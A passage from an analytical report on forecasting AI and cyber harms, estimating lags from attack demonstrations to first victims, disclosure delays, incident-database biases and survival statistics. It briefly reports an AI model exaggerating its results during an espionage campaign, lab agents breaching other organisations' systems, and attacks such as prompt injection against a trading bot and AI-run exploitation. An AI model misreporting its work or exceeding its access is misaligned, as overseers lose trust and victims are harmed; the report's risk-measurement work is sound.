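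One malicious package, unused-imports, may already qualify, but accounts of it conflict. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Attacks* says that models generated its name in place of a real one, eslint-plugin-unused-imports. DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack* says the attacker meant to catch developers who confuse the two names, a mistake people made long before language models. Xygeni also cites about 233 weekly downloads in early 2026 as evidence that the package was still drawing victims. By then the npm registry had placed it under a security hold, which normally replaces a package's contents with a harmless placeholder, so those downloads probably harmed nobody.

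### Voice and video fraud

When criminals use a model as a tool, it is usually clear that somebody lost money, but often much harder to establish that the criminals used AI.

| Technique | First public demonstration | First documented harm | Who confirmed it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice cloning | April 2017 | March 2019, a British energy firm | Its insurer | 23 months |
| Live video impersonation | March 2016 | April 2023, a businessman in Fuzhou | Chinese police | About 7 years |
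| Agents that exploit known flaws | April 2024 | September 2025 at the latest, unnamed organisations | Anthropic, whose model the attackers used | 17 months at most |

In April 2017 the Canadian start-up Lyrebird released imitations of Donald Trump, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton, and said it could copy a voice from one minute of speech. Adobe had shown a similar prototype the previous November. In March 2019 the head of a British energy firm transferred €220,000 after a call from someone who sounded like his superior at the German parent company. The insurer Euler Hermes told the Wall Street Journal about the case that August, without naming the firm.

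Euler Hermes concluded that the caller had used voice-generating software, but no published recording or forensic test supports this, and a talented mimic could have done the same. A forecaster who requires government evidence would have to use a larger fraud from January 2020, in which a branch manager authorised transfers of $35 million. In a request for American help that became public in October 2021, investigators in the United Arab Emirates attributed this fraud to a cloned voice. The lag from Lyrebird's demonstration to the fraud would then be 33 months, with another 21 months before outsiders could have learned of it.

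Fake video took longer to go from published research to a documented victim. In March 2016 researchers released Face2Face, which let one person control another's face in a video in real time. The best-known victim of fake video is Arup, a British engineering company. In January 2024 an employee in Hong Kong made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) after a video meeting in which all the other participants were fake. Hong Kong police described the fraud in February, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. This case has the best outside confirmation of any in this section.

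But Arup was probably not the first victim, and the impersonation may not have been live. Police in the Chinese city of Baotou reported in May 2023 that a businessman had sent 4.3 million yuan (about $600,000) to a fraudster who used face-swapping software to pose as his friend on a video call. In the Arup case, the Hong Kong police believed that the criminals had prepared their video in advance from existing recordings, and that the supposed colleagues hardly interacted with the employee. A question about "live" or "real-time" impersonation could therefore resolve no on the Arup case, even though nobody disputes the loss.

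### Intrusions run by AI agents

In April 2024 Fang and colleagues gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 the public descriptions of 15 known flaws. It exploited 13 of them (87%) in a test environment. Without the descriptions, it exploited one. Fang and colleagues estimated the cost at $8.80 per successful exploit, compared with $25 for a human expert. They withheld the agent's instructions, so attackers couldn't simply copy the demonstration.

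On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. The company had detected the campaign in mid-September, 17 months after Fang and colleagues' paper. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, including finding flaws and writing code to exploit them, while people approved the main steps. The attackers broke into a few of the targets. Claude sometimes exaggerated its results, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

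Anthropic could observe the attackers' use of its model, so it has evidence that nobody else has. But it named no victims, and no affected organisation had publicly confirmed an intrusion by the end of 2025. Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let others check for the same attackers. The company also has mixed incentives, since the report both revealed misuse of its product and advertised what the product can do. The account is credible enough to use in a base rate, but it would not be enough to resolve a question yes if that question requires a named victim or a second source.

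The lag is 15 months at most if an earlier campaign matches the 2024 demonstration. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, and whom it had stopped in July. The match is debatable because Anthropic put less emphasis on the exploitation of known flaws in its account of this campaign.

### Whether cheaper crimes arrive sooner

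All three techniques in the second table have reported victims, while most of those in the first have no identifiable victims. One possible reason is that voice cloning, fake video and hacking agents make existing crimes easier. Fraudsters already posed as company directors and intruders already exploited known flaws, but someone who alters a road sign would need a new way to profit from it.

To test this, we need to sort the techniques by what a forecaster could have seen when each was demonstrated. That excludes spam filter evasion, which attackers used before anyone demonstrated it, and chatbot manipulation, which had not been demonstrated before the attack on Tay. Six of the remaining nine techniques offered an easier way to commit an existing crime: voice cloning, fake video, hacking agents, fake faces for identity checks, malicious model files and invented packages. Four of those six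 have documented victims. The three techniques that did not offer this (calculated adversarial inputs, altered road signs and poisoned data) have no documented victims.

If the four techniques with victims were drawn at random from the nine, all four would fall among the six about 12% of the time. If one of the survey's poisoning reports is genuine, the resulting split, or a more uneven one, would occur by chance about 40% of the time. The evidence therefore somewhat supports the claim but doesn't establish it. Anyone who sorts the cases today also already knows which techniques had victims, which could bias the sorting.

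Several cases go against the claim. Fake video made an established fraud easier but took seven years to produce a documented victim. Malicious model files and invented packages offered new ways to commit an old crime, spreading malware, but neither has an identified victim after more than five and three years respectively. Tay is the opposite kind of counterexample, because its users had no existing crime to make easier, yet they disabled it within a day for amusement, without spending anything.

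Model files and invented packages are like most of the older techniques without victims in that attackers already have easier ways to get the same result. They can register a misspelling of a popular package name for free, or persuade people to run an ordinary script, as attackers did with the fake OpenAI page.

A crime also has to become cheaper for criminals, and a laboratory demonstration may not achieve that. Face2Face was a research system that its creators didn't release. DeepFaceLive, a free program for swapping faces in live video, appeared in 2021, about two years before the Fuzhou fraud. Claude Code became available in February 2025, about seven months before Anthropic detected the espionage campaign. These shorter intervals are a weak basis for the next forecast because they start from tools chosen after the harm occurred.

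## From the first victim to the public record

Counts of reported incidents depend on both when the harm happens and when somebody makes it public. Suppose attackers harm ten victims in each of January, February and March. By 31 March, reports have appeared for five of the January cases, three of the February cases and one of the March cases. The public count falls steeply from month to month, although the number of victims stayed the same.

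The expected number of reports by a deadline T is

R(T) = Σ h(t) × G(T − t)

where h(t) is the number of harms on day t and G(d) is the share of harms that become public within d days. G never reaches 1, because some victims never find out and others never tell anyone.

In the invented example, the contractor took 48 days to detect the theft, and the clinic took another 55 to notify its patients. Real cases go through the same stages, and most AI incidents also need press coverage before a database records them.

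### Detection

In the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, attackers were inside for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 days in 2024. Kutscher gives a median of 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who got jobs under false identities.

Detection time also depends on who notices the intruder. Help Net Security reports a median of about nine days when the organisation found the intruder itself and 25 days, up from 11 a year earlier, when an outsider told it. The 25-day figure is probably the better guide to attacks on hosted AI assistants, because the vendor holds the logs and the customer may learn of a theft only from the vendor.

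These medians exclude intrusions that nobody has found yet, so the true delay is longer. The investigations also mostly cover ordinary break-ins. Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

When an intrusion is detected late, the evidence of how the attacker got in may also be gone. Kutscher describes malware that stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days. A victim may then report a loss that no investigator can trace to a particular flaw or technique. Such a case will never count towards a forecasting question that requires a traced cause.

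### The decision to disclose

A victim that discovers an attack may have good reasons to keep quiet, and the law requires disclosure only in some cases. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data, but the regulator need not publish the notice. Rules the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 require listed companies to file a public report within four business days of deciding that an incident is material. US health-privacy rules allow up to 60 days to notify patients, so the clinic's 55 days would have been just within the limit.

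These periods start when the organisation learns of the breach or judges it serious, so the laws shorten the second stage but not the first. Duties on AI developers can also produce reports that outsiders never see. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but the definition is narrow, the reports are confidential, and the state publishes only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. There is no settled model for wider duties. The proposals surveyed in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) differ in design and sometimes have conflicting aims.

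Voluntary reports can also fail to create a public record, even when victims submit them promptly. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs a site where anyone can submit an AI incident, but it shares the anonymised data only with a group of trusted contributors.

### Four cases from AI laboratories

In 2026, AI agents belonging to several laboratories got into other organisations' systems. No outside attacker was involved, so these cases don't belong in a base rate for exploitation. They are useful here only for measuring how long disclosure takes.

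| System or company | Event | Disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July, to the public | 5 days from the start |
| Portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | 18 June | 10 September, to the Australian government | 84 days |
| Breaches during Anthropic's tests | From April | 30 July, to the public | 91 to 120 days from the first |
| Google's case | May | About 19 September, when Google confirmed it | About 111 to 141 days |

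The ranges in the last two rows allow for any day in April or May. The end points also differ. The Medicare figure measures the time until the government knew, and a question that required a public report might have taken longer to resolve.

Hugging Face's disclosure of the breach of its own systems was by far the fastest of the four. The other three took around three months or more. Four cases are too few to establish a typical delay, and they are probably biased towards short delays because they exclude any similar events that laboratories have not yet disclosed.

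The four events took place between April and July, but all the disclosures came between 16 July and about 19 September. Someone who counted public cases on 15 July would have found none, although at least three of the four had already begun. The Hugging Face disclosure may have prompted other laboratories to search their records, or made it harder for them to stay silent. Either would have changed the reporting rate for events earlier in the year.

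### What each database accepts

The AI Incident Database depends on reports that are already public. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets five tests for a new entry: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence, which can come from a single source. Near harm means that a real target came close to a loss and something other than the system's own safeguards prevented it.

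Editors normally file a demonstration without a victim as an "issue" rather than an incident. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, wrote that such issues had accumulated in the review queue over the database's first two years. The rule keeps most proofs of concept out of the incident count, but an incident entry still doesn't prove harm, because the editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, a study of more than 750 entries, concludes that some uncertainty is unavoidable.

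One entry is relevant to the search for the first victim of prompt injection. In it, a user of the social network X reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot transfer $200,000 in tokens. This is probably the theft that Rescana's alert put at $175,000. The entry gives forecasters a date to check, 4 May 2026, but its title includes the word "reportedly".

The database also has gaps. None of the 257 titles added between February and July 2026 mentions Cline, the best-documented victim of indirect prompt injection so far, so a forecaster who relied on the database alone would have missed it.

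Press coverage determines much of what enters AI incident databases. According to Atherton and McGregor, English-language reports, wealthy countries and prominent companies are probably overrepresented, and harm inside private organisations is easy to miss. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, adds that such databases rely on reports from the public, volunteers to enter data, and irregular donations. An incident may therefore go unrecorded until a journalist reports it and an editor has time to process it.

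The OECD's AI incidents monitor has almost no delay at the last stage because it is automated. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models then classify each event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. An incident requires actual harm, but a hazard only has to be an event that could plausibly lead to harm, so a demonstration can qualify as a hazard. The software runs daily on news events that are one to four days old.

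That speed applies only after the press has reported an incident. The software adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. If newspapers cover a breach in May and the company confirms it in September, the monitor may count it twice. In early December 2026 the OECD's site listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards together. A forecaster can't use that total as a count of victims, especially since the monitor recorded Zscaler's sandbox test as a financial loss.

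MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies. MITRE (2024) bases these studies on either real attacks or realistic exercises by red teams, who attack a system with its owner's permission. For example, slides by MITRE (2024) present the attacks on Ray as active exploitation, but label Morris II, an AI worm that researchers built, "Exercise". According to Cunningham (2026), ATLAS added a filter in May 2026 for how mature a technique is. The filter can help narrow a search, but readers still need to check whether each case study involved a victim.

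ATLAS is too selective to show how often attacks happen. Trend Micro, which contributed a case study in 2025, said that MITRE had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020. Even for a real incident, the reported loss needs checking. MITRE cites losses of over $77 million from an attack on a foreign tax authority's face recognition. This is evidently the Shanghai case, where a similar figure was the total value of the false invoices, not the tax lost.

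Agreement between two databases is weak confirmation when one takes its reports from the other. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tracker that uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, so any incident that reaches the database late will also reach the tracker late.

### From the incident to the entry

Every three months, the AI Incident Database lists the incidents it has added and when each one happened. The 2026 editions of *AI Incident Roundup* by Atherton (2026) cover three quarters, with the February edition starting in November 2025 and the May edition in February 2026. They don't give the day each incident was added, but they show how old the incidents were.

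| Quarter of entry | Incidents added | From the same quarter | From earlier quarters | Undated | Median incident date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 62 | 45 | 1 | 13 November |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 45 | 64 | 0 | 10 January |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 56 | 88 | 4 | 24 March |

If we treat the middle of each quarter as the typical day of entry, the median delay was about 33 days in the first quarter, 66 in the second and 83 in the third. This increase doesn't necessarily mean that reporting slowed down, because Atherton was searching for older incidents during these months, particularly in news from south-eastern Europe, and adding them raised the median.

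Backlog also distorts the totals, so a rise in additions can look like a surge in new incidents. Atherton (2025) listed 101 additions for August to October 2025, compared with 148 in the latest quarter. The latest total was 39 higher than the previous quarter's, but only 11 of that increase came from incidents in the latest quarter. Another 24 came from older incidents and 4 from undated ones. Bulk additions to KEV catalogues distort software data in the same way.

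Agent and security incidents seem to enter the database faster than others. In the last two quarters, 15 of the 23 incidents in those categories (65%) were dated to the quarter in which they were added, compared with 86 of the other 230 dated incidents (37%). The gap is larger than chance would usually produce, but some of it may come from how editors choose dates. Under their rules, they should use the date of the event if possible and the date of publication only as a last resort. The entry for the espionage campaign run through Claude Code is dated 13 November 2025, the day Anthropic published its report, although the company had detected the campaign in mid-September. With the earlier date, the entry would have counted as two months late.

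### Correcting the latest count

The simplest correction is to divide the number of public incidents by the share that is usually public after the same amount of time. If 12 incidents from last quarter are public, and 40% usually are by this point, the estimated total is 12 ÷ 0.4 = 30, so about 18 incidents have probably happened but are not yet public.

Many questions ask how many reports will exist by a deadline, which is a smaller number. If 70% of a quarter's incidents are usually public three months later, we should expect 0.7 × 30 = 21 to be public by then. Twelve already are, so about nine more reports of last quarter's incidents should appear in the next three months, plus reports of new incidents.

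The estimate of 30 is imprecise. Even if the 40% is exactly right and each incident becomes public independently of the others, a count of 12 is compatible with a true number from about 19 to 48. The 40% is also an estimate. If the real share were 30%, there would be 40 incidents, and if it were 60%, there would be 20.

We can estimate the share from earlier quarters by comparing what was known about each one at the same age with what is known now. The next table rearranges Atherton's lists by incident date.

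| Quarter of the incident | In the database by 31 January 2026 | By 30 April | By 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 62 | 90 | 107 |
| February to April 2026 | – | 45 | 73 |
| May to July 2026 | – | – | 56 |

Older quarters have had longer to accumulate entries, so the fall from 107 to 56 incidents in the last column may not reflect a real decline. At the end of its own quarter, the first group had 62 of the 107 incidents now known, or 58%. Dividing the newest group's 56 incidents by 0.58 gives about 97. The middle group is one quarter older. By that point the first group had 90 of its 107 incidents, or 84%, and the same correction gives the middle group about 87. The corrected series is 107, 87 and 97, which shows no clear trend.

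We can test the method on data available in April. By then, the first group had grown from 62 to 90, so 69% of its known incidents had been in the database at the end of its own quarter. Dividing the second group's 45 by 0.69 gives a prediction of 65 by the end of July, and the actual figure was 73. The prediction was about 11% too low, which is tolerable, but we can learn little from one test about how large the next error might be.

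Even the corrected figures are too low as estimates of the final number, because 107 isn't final either. Of the incidents from August to October 2025, the database added 17 in the following quarter, 9 in the next and 11 in the one after that, so it was still adding them after nine months. No version of this method can recover incidents that are never reported. It estimates the eventual size of the public record, which is usually what forecasting questions are about, but an insurer or regulator who wants the number of victims needs another source.

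### When the correction fails

The method assumes that incidents become public at the same pace as before. Suppose a new law raises the share of incidents that are public by the end of the quarter in which they occur from 40% to 80%. If 15 incidents occur, 12 are public by then, and a forecaster who still divides by 0.4 gets 30, twice the true number. A scandal can also cause an overestimate by prompting journalists to look for similar cases. When press interest fades, the estimate is too low. If 30 incidents occur but only 20% become public by the end of the quarter, the forecaster counts 6 and estimates 15.

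A single editor's choice of topic can change the estimated rate. Reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election led Atherton to look for earlier cases there, and 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July came from that search. Eight dated from the same quarter and five from November to January. Without the 15, the newest group would have 48 incidents and the oldest 102, and the same calculation would give about 79 incidents for May to July instead of 97, almost a fifth lower.

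The correction also fails when nothing is public yet, because zero divided by any share is zero. Nothing was public about the laboratories' agents on 15 July, for example. For a new kind of incident, a forecaster has to start with the rate for similar cases and ask how many of the new incidents could have happened without anyone reporting them. With a typical delay of three months, a quarter without reports is weak evidence that nothing happened.

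The ages of newly reported incidents give some indication of whether the rate has changed. If most new reports concern events from a year ago, somebody is probably working through a backlog, and those reports should be added to the quarters in which the events took place. If incidents from the last few weeks are appearing much faster than they used to, the old share is out of date. Until a few quarters of new data exist, calculating with both the old and new shares and reporting the range is safer. In the new law example, 12 public incidents would give an estimate of 15 to 30.

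## Calculating a rate when most cases are unfinished

The earlier sections give usable dates for 21 attack techniques, counting the two SS7 attacks separately. Eleven have a documented victim, with a median lag of three years between publication and the first documented victim. The other ten might have a first victim next year, in 20 years or never. When the calculation includes all 21 techniques, the median lag is about seven years.

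A technique without a victim is a censored case, which means we know only that its lag is longer than the time from its demonstration to the last search for victims. Censoring concerns harms that may still happen, unlike the correction for late reports in the previous section, which deals with harms that already have.

### Dropping the unfinished cases, or calling them safe

Suppose researchers demonstrated ten techniques ten years ago and another ten two years ago. In each group, two techniques have a first victim within two years, and four more have one in the following eight years. Today's record of techniques with victims therefore contains six from the older group and two from the newer one.

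Dropping unfinished cases makes lags look shorter than they are, because a recent demonstration can contribute only a short lag. If a forecaster drops the 12 techniques without victims, eight lags remain, and four of them are under two years. In the older group, where ten years of results are complete, only two of the six lags are that short.

A forecaster who keeps the 12 techniques with no documented victim yet, but counts them as safe, makes a different mistake. This gives a rate of 8 out of 20, or 40%, although 60% will have a victim within ten years.

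Published research can lose slow cases in the same way. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2023) measured how long software projects take to fix known flaws. It had about 97,700 cases, each one flaw in one project, but analysed only the 62,800 with a lifetime under 365 days. Among these, the median fix took 34 days, and 20% took more than 150. If all the excluded cases took longer than a year, the median for the full set would be somewhat under 150 days, roughly four times the published figure.

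### A survival curve by hand

The Kaplan–Meier method uses each case for as long as somebody watched it. Each time a technique has its first victim, we calculate what fraction of the techniques still under observation escaped, and multiply these fractions together. Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, give the formula, which they apply to unfixed flaws:

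S(t) = product of (1 − dₖ/nₖ) over all event times tₖ up to t

Here S(t) is the share of techniques still without a victim at time t, dₖ is the number whose first victim occurs at time tₖ, and nₖ is the number under observation and without a victim just before tₖ.

In the invented example, four of the 20 techniques have a victim in the first two years, which leaves 16/20, or 0.8, without one. After that, only the eight remaining older techniques are still being observed. Four of them have a victim, which leaves 4/8, or 0.5. Multiplying gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so 60% have a victim within ten years. That is the right answer, even though nobody has observed the newer group for more than two years.

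The real set consists of the 11 older rows, six attacks on AI models, three kinds of attack made with AI, and indirect prompt injection. It leaves out evading spam filters and manipulating chatbots that learn, because no demonstration preceded those attacks. Where the record gives a range of dates for the first victim, the calculation uses the latest date. The ten years for extortion by encryption count as 120 months. Poisoned training data counts as having no victim up to 2022, because the only reports are anonymous and undated.

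| Months since the demonstration | Technique with its first victim | Under observation just before | Share still without a victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Agents that exploit known flaws | 21 | 95% |
| 22 | Package-name confusion | 20 | 90% |
| 23 | Voice cloning | 19 | 86% |
| 25 | SS7, intercepting texts | 18 | 81% |
| 28 | Fake faces | 17 | 76% |
| 36 | Indirect prompt injection | 16 | 71% |
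| 38 | SQL injection | 14 | 66% |
| 41 | Forged MD5 certificates | 13 | 61% |
| 64 | SS7, locating phones | 11 | 56% |
| 85 | Live video impersonation | 9 | 49% |
| 120 | Extortion by encryption | 5 | 40% |

The count falls from 16 to 14 between months 36 and 38 because prompt injection has its first victim and the record for packages with invented names ends at month 37. The next share is therefore 71% × 13/14, or 66%. Packages with invented names count as a technique without a victim for 37 months and don't affect the curve after that.

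On this curve, 39% of the techniques have a documented victim within five years and 60% within ten. The share without a documented victim first falls below half at month 85, so the median lag is about seven years.

With only 21 cases, the 95% intervals are wide, from 22% to 63% at five years and from 37% to 84% at ten. After month 120 only four techniques remain, and none of them has a victim. The intervals also assume that the cases are independent, which isn't quite true because altered road signs are one form of adversarial input. They don't account for how the cases were chosen, either. Most of these techniques are famous, so the curve probably overstates the risk from an ordinary demonstration.

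The method also requires that the time at which observation ends be unrelated to the risk. This is roughly true here because the searches ended on dates that suited the researchers. It would not be true if people stopped looking for victims of the techniques that seemed least dangerous, because the curve would then be based on the more dangerous ones.

### Techniques that may never harm anyone

The Kaplan–Meier curve treats every technique without a victim as still waiting for one. A second model allows some techniques to stay harmless for good:

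S(t) = (1 − p) + p × Su(t)

Here p is the share of techniques that ever harm anyone, and Su(t) is the fraction of those that have had no victim by time t. This is the earlier formula P(t) = s × F(t) written in terms of survival, with p replacing s and Su(t) replacing 1 − F(t).

The model gives the chance that a technique will eventually harm someone after t quiet years. A technique can be quiet for two reasons: it will never harm anyone, which has probability 1 − p, or its first victim is still to come, which has probability p × Su(t). The chance of eventual harm is the second probability divided by the sum of both:

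p × Su(t) ÷ [(1 − p) + p × Su(t)]

If the curve levels off at 40%, then p, the share of techniques that eventually harm someone, is 0.6. A little over five years after the demonstration, about 58% of techniques have no victim, so Su, the share of eventually harmful techniques that still have no victim, is 0.3. Out of 100 techniques, 40 will never harm anyone, and 18 of the other 60 have yet to do so. A technique with no victim by then is one of those 58, so its chance of eventually harming someone is 0.18/0.58, or about 31%, roughly half the initial 60%.

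The result depends heavily on p. With Su still at 0.3, the ten-year interval of 37% to 84% for p gives a chance of eventual harm between 15% and 61%. If the sample overrepresents famous cases and the true p is 10%, the chance is 3%.

More data of the same age would not determine p, because a curve that is flat between years 10 and 15 could mean either that the remaining techniques are harmless or that their victims will appear in year 20. The value of p matters less for a forecast with a near deadline, which depends mostly on how steep the curve is over the next year or two.

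For single flaws, a shorter quiet period is informative. The earlier estimates were that a flaw with public exploit code has a 4% chance of being exploited, and that 56% of the patched flaws attackers do exploit are exploited within a month. If a month passes with no sign of an attack, the chance of exploitation drops from 4% to 0.0176/0.9776, or 1.8%.

### Slow cases that are missing altogether

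Many charts of exploitation speed include only flaws that attackers have already exploited. They leave out flaws that will be exploited later, so exploitation looks faster in recent years even if attackers' behavior hasn't changed. This is called right truncation, and it differs from censoring, where unfinished cases remain in the dataset.

Suppose the lag never changes and follows an exponential distribution, the pattern produced by a constant risk per day, with a median of 298 days. The fraction of eventually exploited flaws that attackers reach within t days is then

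F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/298)

For flaws that have been public for 180 days, F is 34%. The chart contains only that 34%, so its median is the day by which attackers had exploited half of those flaws, or 17% of the full group. Solving 1 − 2^(−m/298) = 0.171 gives a median, m, of 81 days.

| Days since publication | Share of eventual cases already visible | Median lag in the chart |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 19% | 43 days |
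| 180 | 34% | 81 days |
| 365 | 57% | 145 days |
| 730 | 82% | 226 days |
| 1,825 | 99% | 292 days |

If each row were a group of flaws from a different year, the chart would seem to show exploitation getting almost seven times faster, even though the attacks had not changed.

The median lag in Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data is 298 days, and the real lags are much more spread out than the exponential pattern. A quarter of their flaws had evidence of exploitation within 27.6 days, and less than half had it by day 180. A median calculated on day 180, using only the flaws with evidence by then, would fall within the fastest quarter of all the flaws. It would be under 28 days, about a tenth of the final figure.

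Comparing groups over the same fixed window, as Mosk does, corrects for this, though late reports will still be missing. Garrity instead shades the parts of his chart that will still grow.

### The Zero Day Clock

The best-known chart of sharply falling exploitation times comes from the Zero Day Clock, a website that groups exploited flaws by the year in their CVE number. Zero Day Clock's *Methodology* gives the figures as of May 2026. The last two columns below are calculated from its percentages.

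| Year | Exploited flaws | Median days to exploitation | Exploited by publication day | Number by publication day | Number later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 19% | 52 | 221 |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 31% | 151 | 335 |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 42% | 212 | 293 |
| 2024 | 620 | 0.5 | 48% | 298 | 322 |
| 2025 | 483 | 0 | 54% | 261 | 222 |
| 2026, to May | 44 | 0 | 68% | 30 | 14 |

Between 2024 and 2025, the share exploited by publication day rose from 48% to 54%, but the number fell from 298 to 261. The share rose only because the 2025 group had fewer cases exploited after publication day, and there had been a year less for those cases to appear. If the 2025 group eventually has as many of these later cases as the 2024 group already has, its share will fall to 45%, below the 2024 share. Truncation could therefore explain all of the apparent acceleration.

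Most of the apparent rise between 2018 and 2023 in the share of flaws exploited by publication day, from 19% to 42%, also disappears when the two groups are watched for similar lengths of time. Half of the 2018 group, about 137 flaws, had been exploited by day 771. Of those, 52 had been exploited by publication day, so someone calculating the share on day 771 would have got 38%. The 2023 group was watched for 861 to 1,226 days, and shortening that to 771 would raise its 42% slightly. The fall in the median time to exploitation, from 771 days to 5.3, would also shrink, but the yearly table isn't detailed enough to show by how much.

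The older years have the opposite problem. Jericho (2026) points out in *Zero Day Clock* that almost nobody kept records of exploited flaws in 2018, so researchers had to reconstruct many early cases later. He works on VulnDB, a competing commercial database, so he has an interest in the comparison but also has access to better dates. For 2024 he found 89 zero-days in VulnDB, against 320 in the Clock's chart. He also noticed that the site defined the interval as ending at confirmed exploitation in one place and at the availability of an exploit in another. The method still uses exploit-code dates for some flaws from before 2022.

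Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, tested the trend against the EU's vulnerability database. The median time from publication to catalogue listing was 202 days for flaws published in 2021, 24 for 2022 and 5 for 2023. As he acknowledges, 1,628 of the 1,632 records also appear in CISA's catalogue, so they provide little independent evidence. That catalogue opened in November 2021, so any flaw published in January of that year took at least nine months to be listed. The drop from 24 days to 5 is better evidence, because the flaws from both years had been public for at least two and a half years when he collected the data. It suggests that listings got faster, but not necessarily that attacks did.

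The Zero Day Clock project's *The Collapse* claims that the decline is not "a trend that stabilizes". The project originally fitted an exponential curve to the yearly medians and did not list missing slow cases among the method's limitations. Mayoral-Vilches reports that the curve has an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, and reaches a median of one day in 2028. But the table already shows half a day for 2024. The fit is poor support for a forecast because roughly three quarters of the variation comes from 2018 and 2019, the years with the least reliable dates, so a curve can miss the recent years and still score 0.98.

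The site has also published survival curves. The 2026 curve includes only flaws that attackers had already exploited, which leaves out almost all of the flaws published that year. It therefore has to reach zero by the age of the oldest flaw in the group. Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI* misreads this curve when it concludes that no vulnerabilities remain unexploited after six weeks.

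By September 2026 the Zero Day Clock home page compared each unfinished year with earlier years at the same point in the calendar. This makes the comparison of counts fairer but doesn't correct the older medians. The page counted 57,883 new CVEs and 674 catalogue listings in eight months, and warned against dividing one by the other.

### Grouping by the date of exploitation

Some reports group flaws by when attackers first exploited them, as VulnCheck does for its half-yearly medians. Slow cases that attackers have yet to exploit will belong to later groups, so they aren't missing from the current one. But more new flaws appeared in recent years than in earlier ones, which lowers the typical age of the flaws exploited in 2026.

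With the exponential lag, a median of 298 days corresponds to a rate of 0.85 a year. If the number of flaws that attackers will eventually exploit grows by 45% a year, the continuous growth rate is 0.37. The lags in each year's group then follow an exponential distribution with a rate of 0.85 + 0.37 = 1.22, which has a median of 207 days. At 20% growth, the median would be 245 days.

A steady growth rate makes every year's median too short by the same amount, so it doesn't create a trend. The median falls when growth speeds up, and would recover if growth stopped. Growth in published CVEs is the wrong measure if most of the additional flaws never attract attackers. The number exploited within a month hardly changed during the latest surge in CVEs, so growth may explain only a small part of the recent fall in VulnCheck's median.

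### Small samples

When none of n cases has had a victim, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit on the risk of about 3/n. If each case has a risk q, the chance of seeing no victims is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n.

None of the 21 techniques had a documented victim within a year of its demonstration, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/21, or 14%, for the first year. The true risk could be anywhere below that, and 14% is not a best estimate. Direct prompt injection is not in the set, but users disabled the Remoteli.io bot with it within days. If the technique were added and that prank counted as harm, the record would be one in 22, and the rule of three would no longer apply because it requires zero cases.

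When there have been a few events, the Gamma–Poisson method gives a forecast that allows for uncertainty about the rate. A Poisson distribution describes how many events to expect at a given rate, and a gamma distribution describes which rates are plausible given the record. After k events in E technique-years, the chance of at least one event in the next h technique-years is

1 − [(b + E)/(b + E + h)]^(a + k)

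A technique-year is one technique watched for one year before its first victim. The forecaster can use the terms *a* and *b* to add outside evidence of *a* events in *b* years. Both are zero if there is none.

Six of the 21 techniques had their first victim within three years, over a total of about 58 technique-years. If we round that total to 60, the chance that a technique without a victim will have one in the next year is 1 − (60/61)⁶, or about 9%. The 95% interval for the yearly chance is 4% to 18%. Adding outside evidence equivalent to one event in 20 technique-years would lower the central estimate to 8%, a small change compared with the uncertainty from the small sample.

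The calculation assumes a constant rate, so it gives the same 9% for a technique demonstrated last week and for one that has gone 15 years without a documented victim. Data on individual flaws show how wrong that assumption can be. In *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old*, Heaton (2026) measured the time from publication to listing in CISA's catalogue for 1,732 flaws and found a median of 242 days. The daily rates below are calculated from his counts.

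| Days after publication | Not yet listed at the start | Listed in the period | Average daily rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 1,501 | 201 | 2.1% |
| 8 to 30 | 1,300 | 130 | 0.46% |
| 31 to 365 | 1,170 | 390 | 0.12% |
| 366 to 1,348 | 780 | about 347 | 0.06% |

A constant rate with a median of 242 days would put 2% of the flaws in the catalogue by day 7 and leave 2% to be listed after day 1,348. The actual share was 25% in each case, with the early group including flaws listed on or before the day of publication. Some of the late listings are old flaws that CISA added in bulk when the catalogue opened, which probably inflates the late share but doesn't affect the high rate in the first week.

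The rate can fall even when attackers stay just as interested. If some flaws are easy to exploit and others are hard, attackers exploit most of the easy ones early, and the remaining flaws have a lower average risk. Forecasts that assume a constant rate are then too low for new flaws and too high for old ones.

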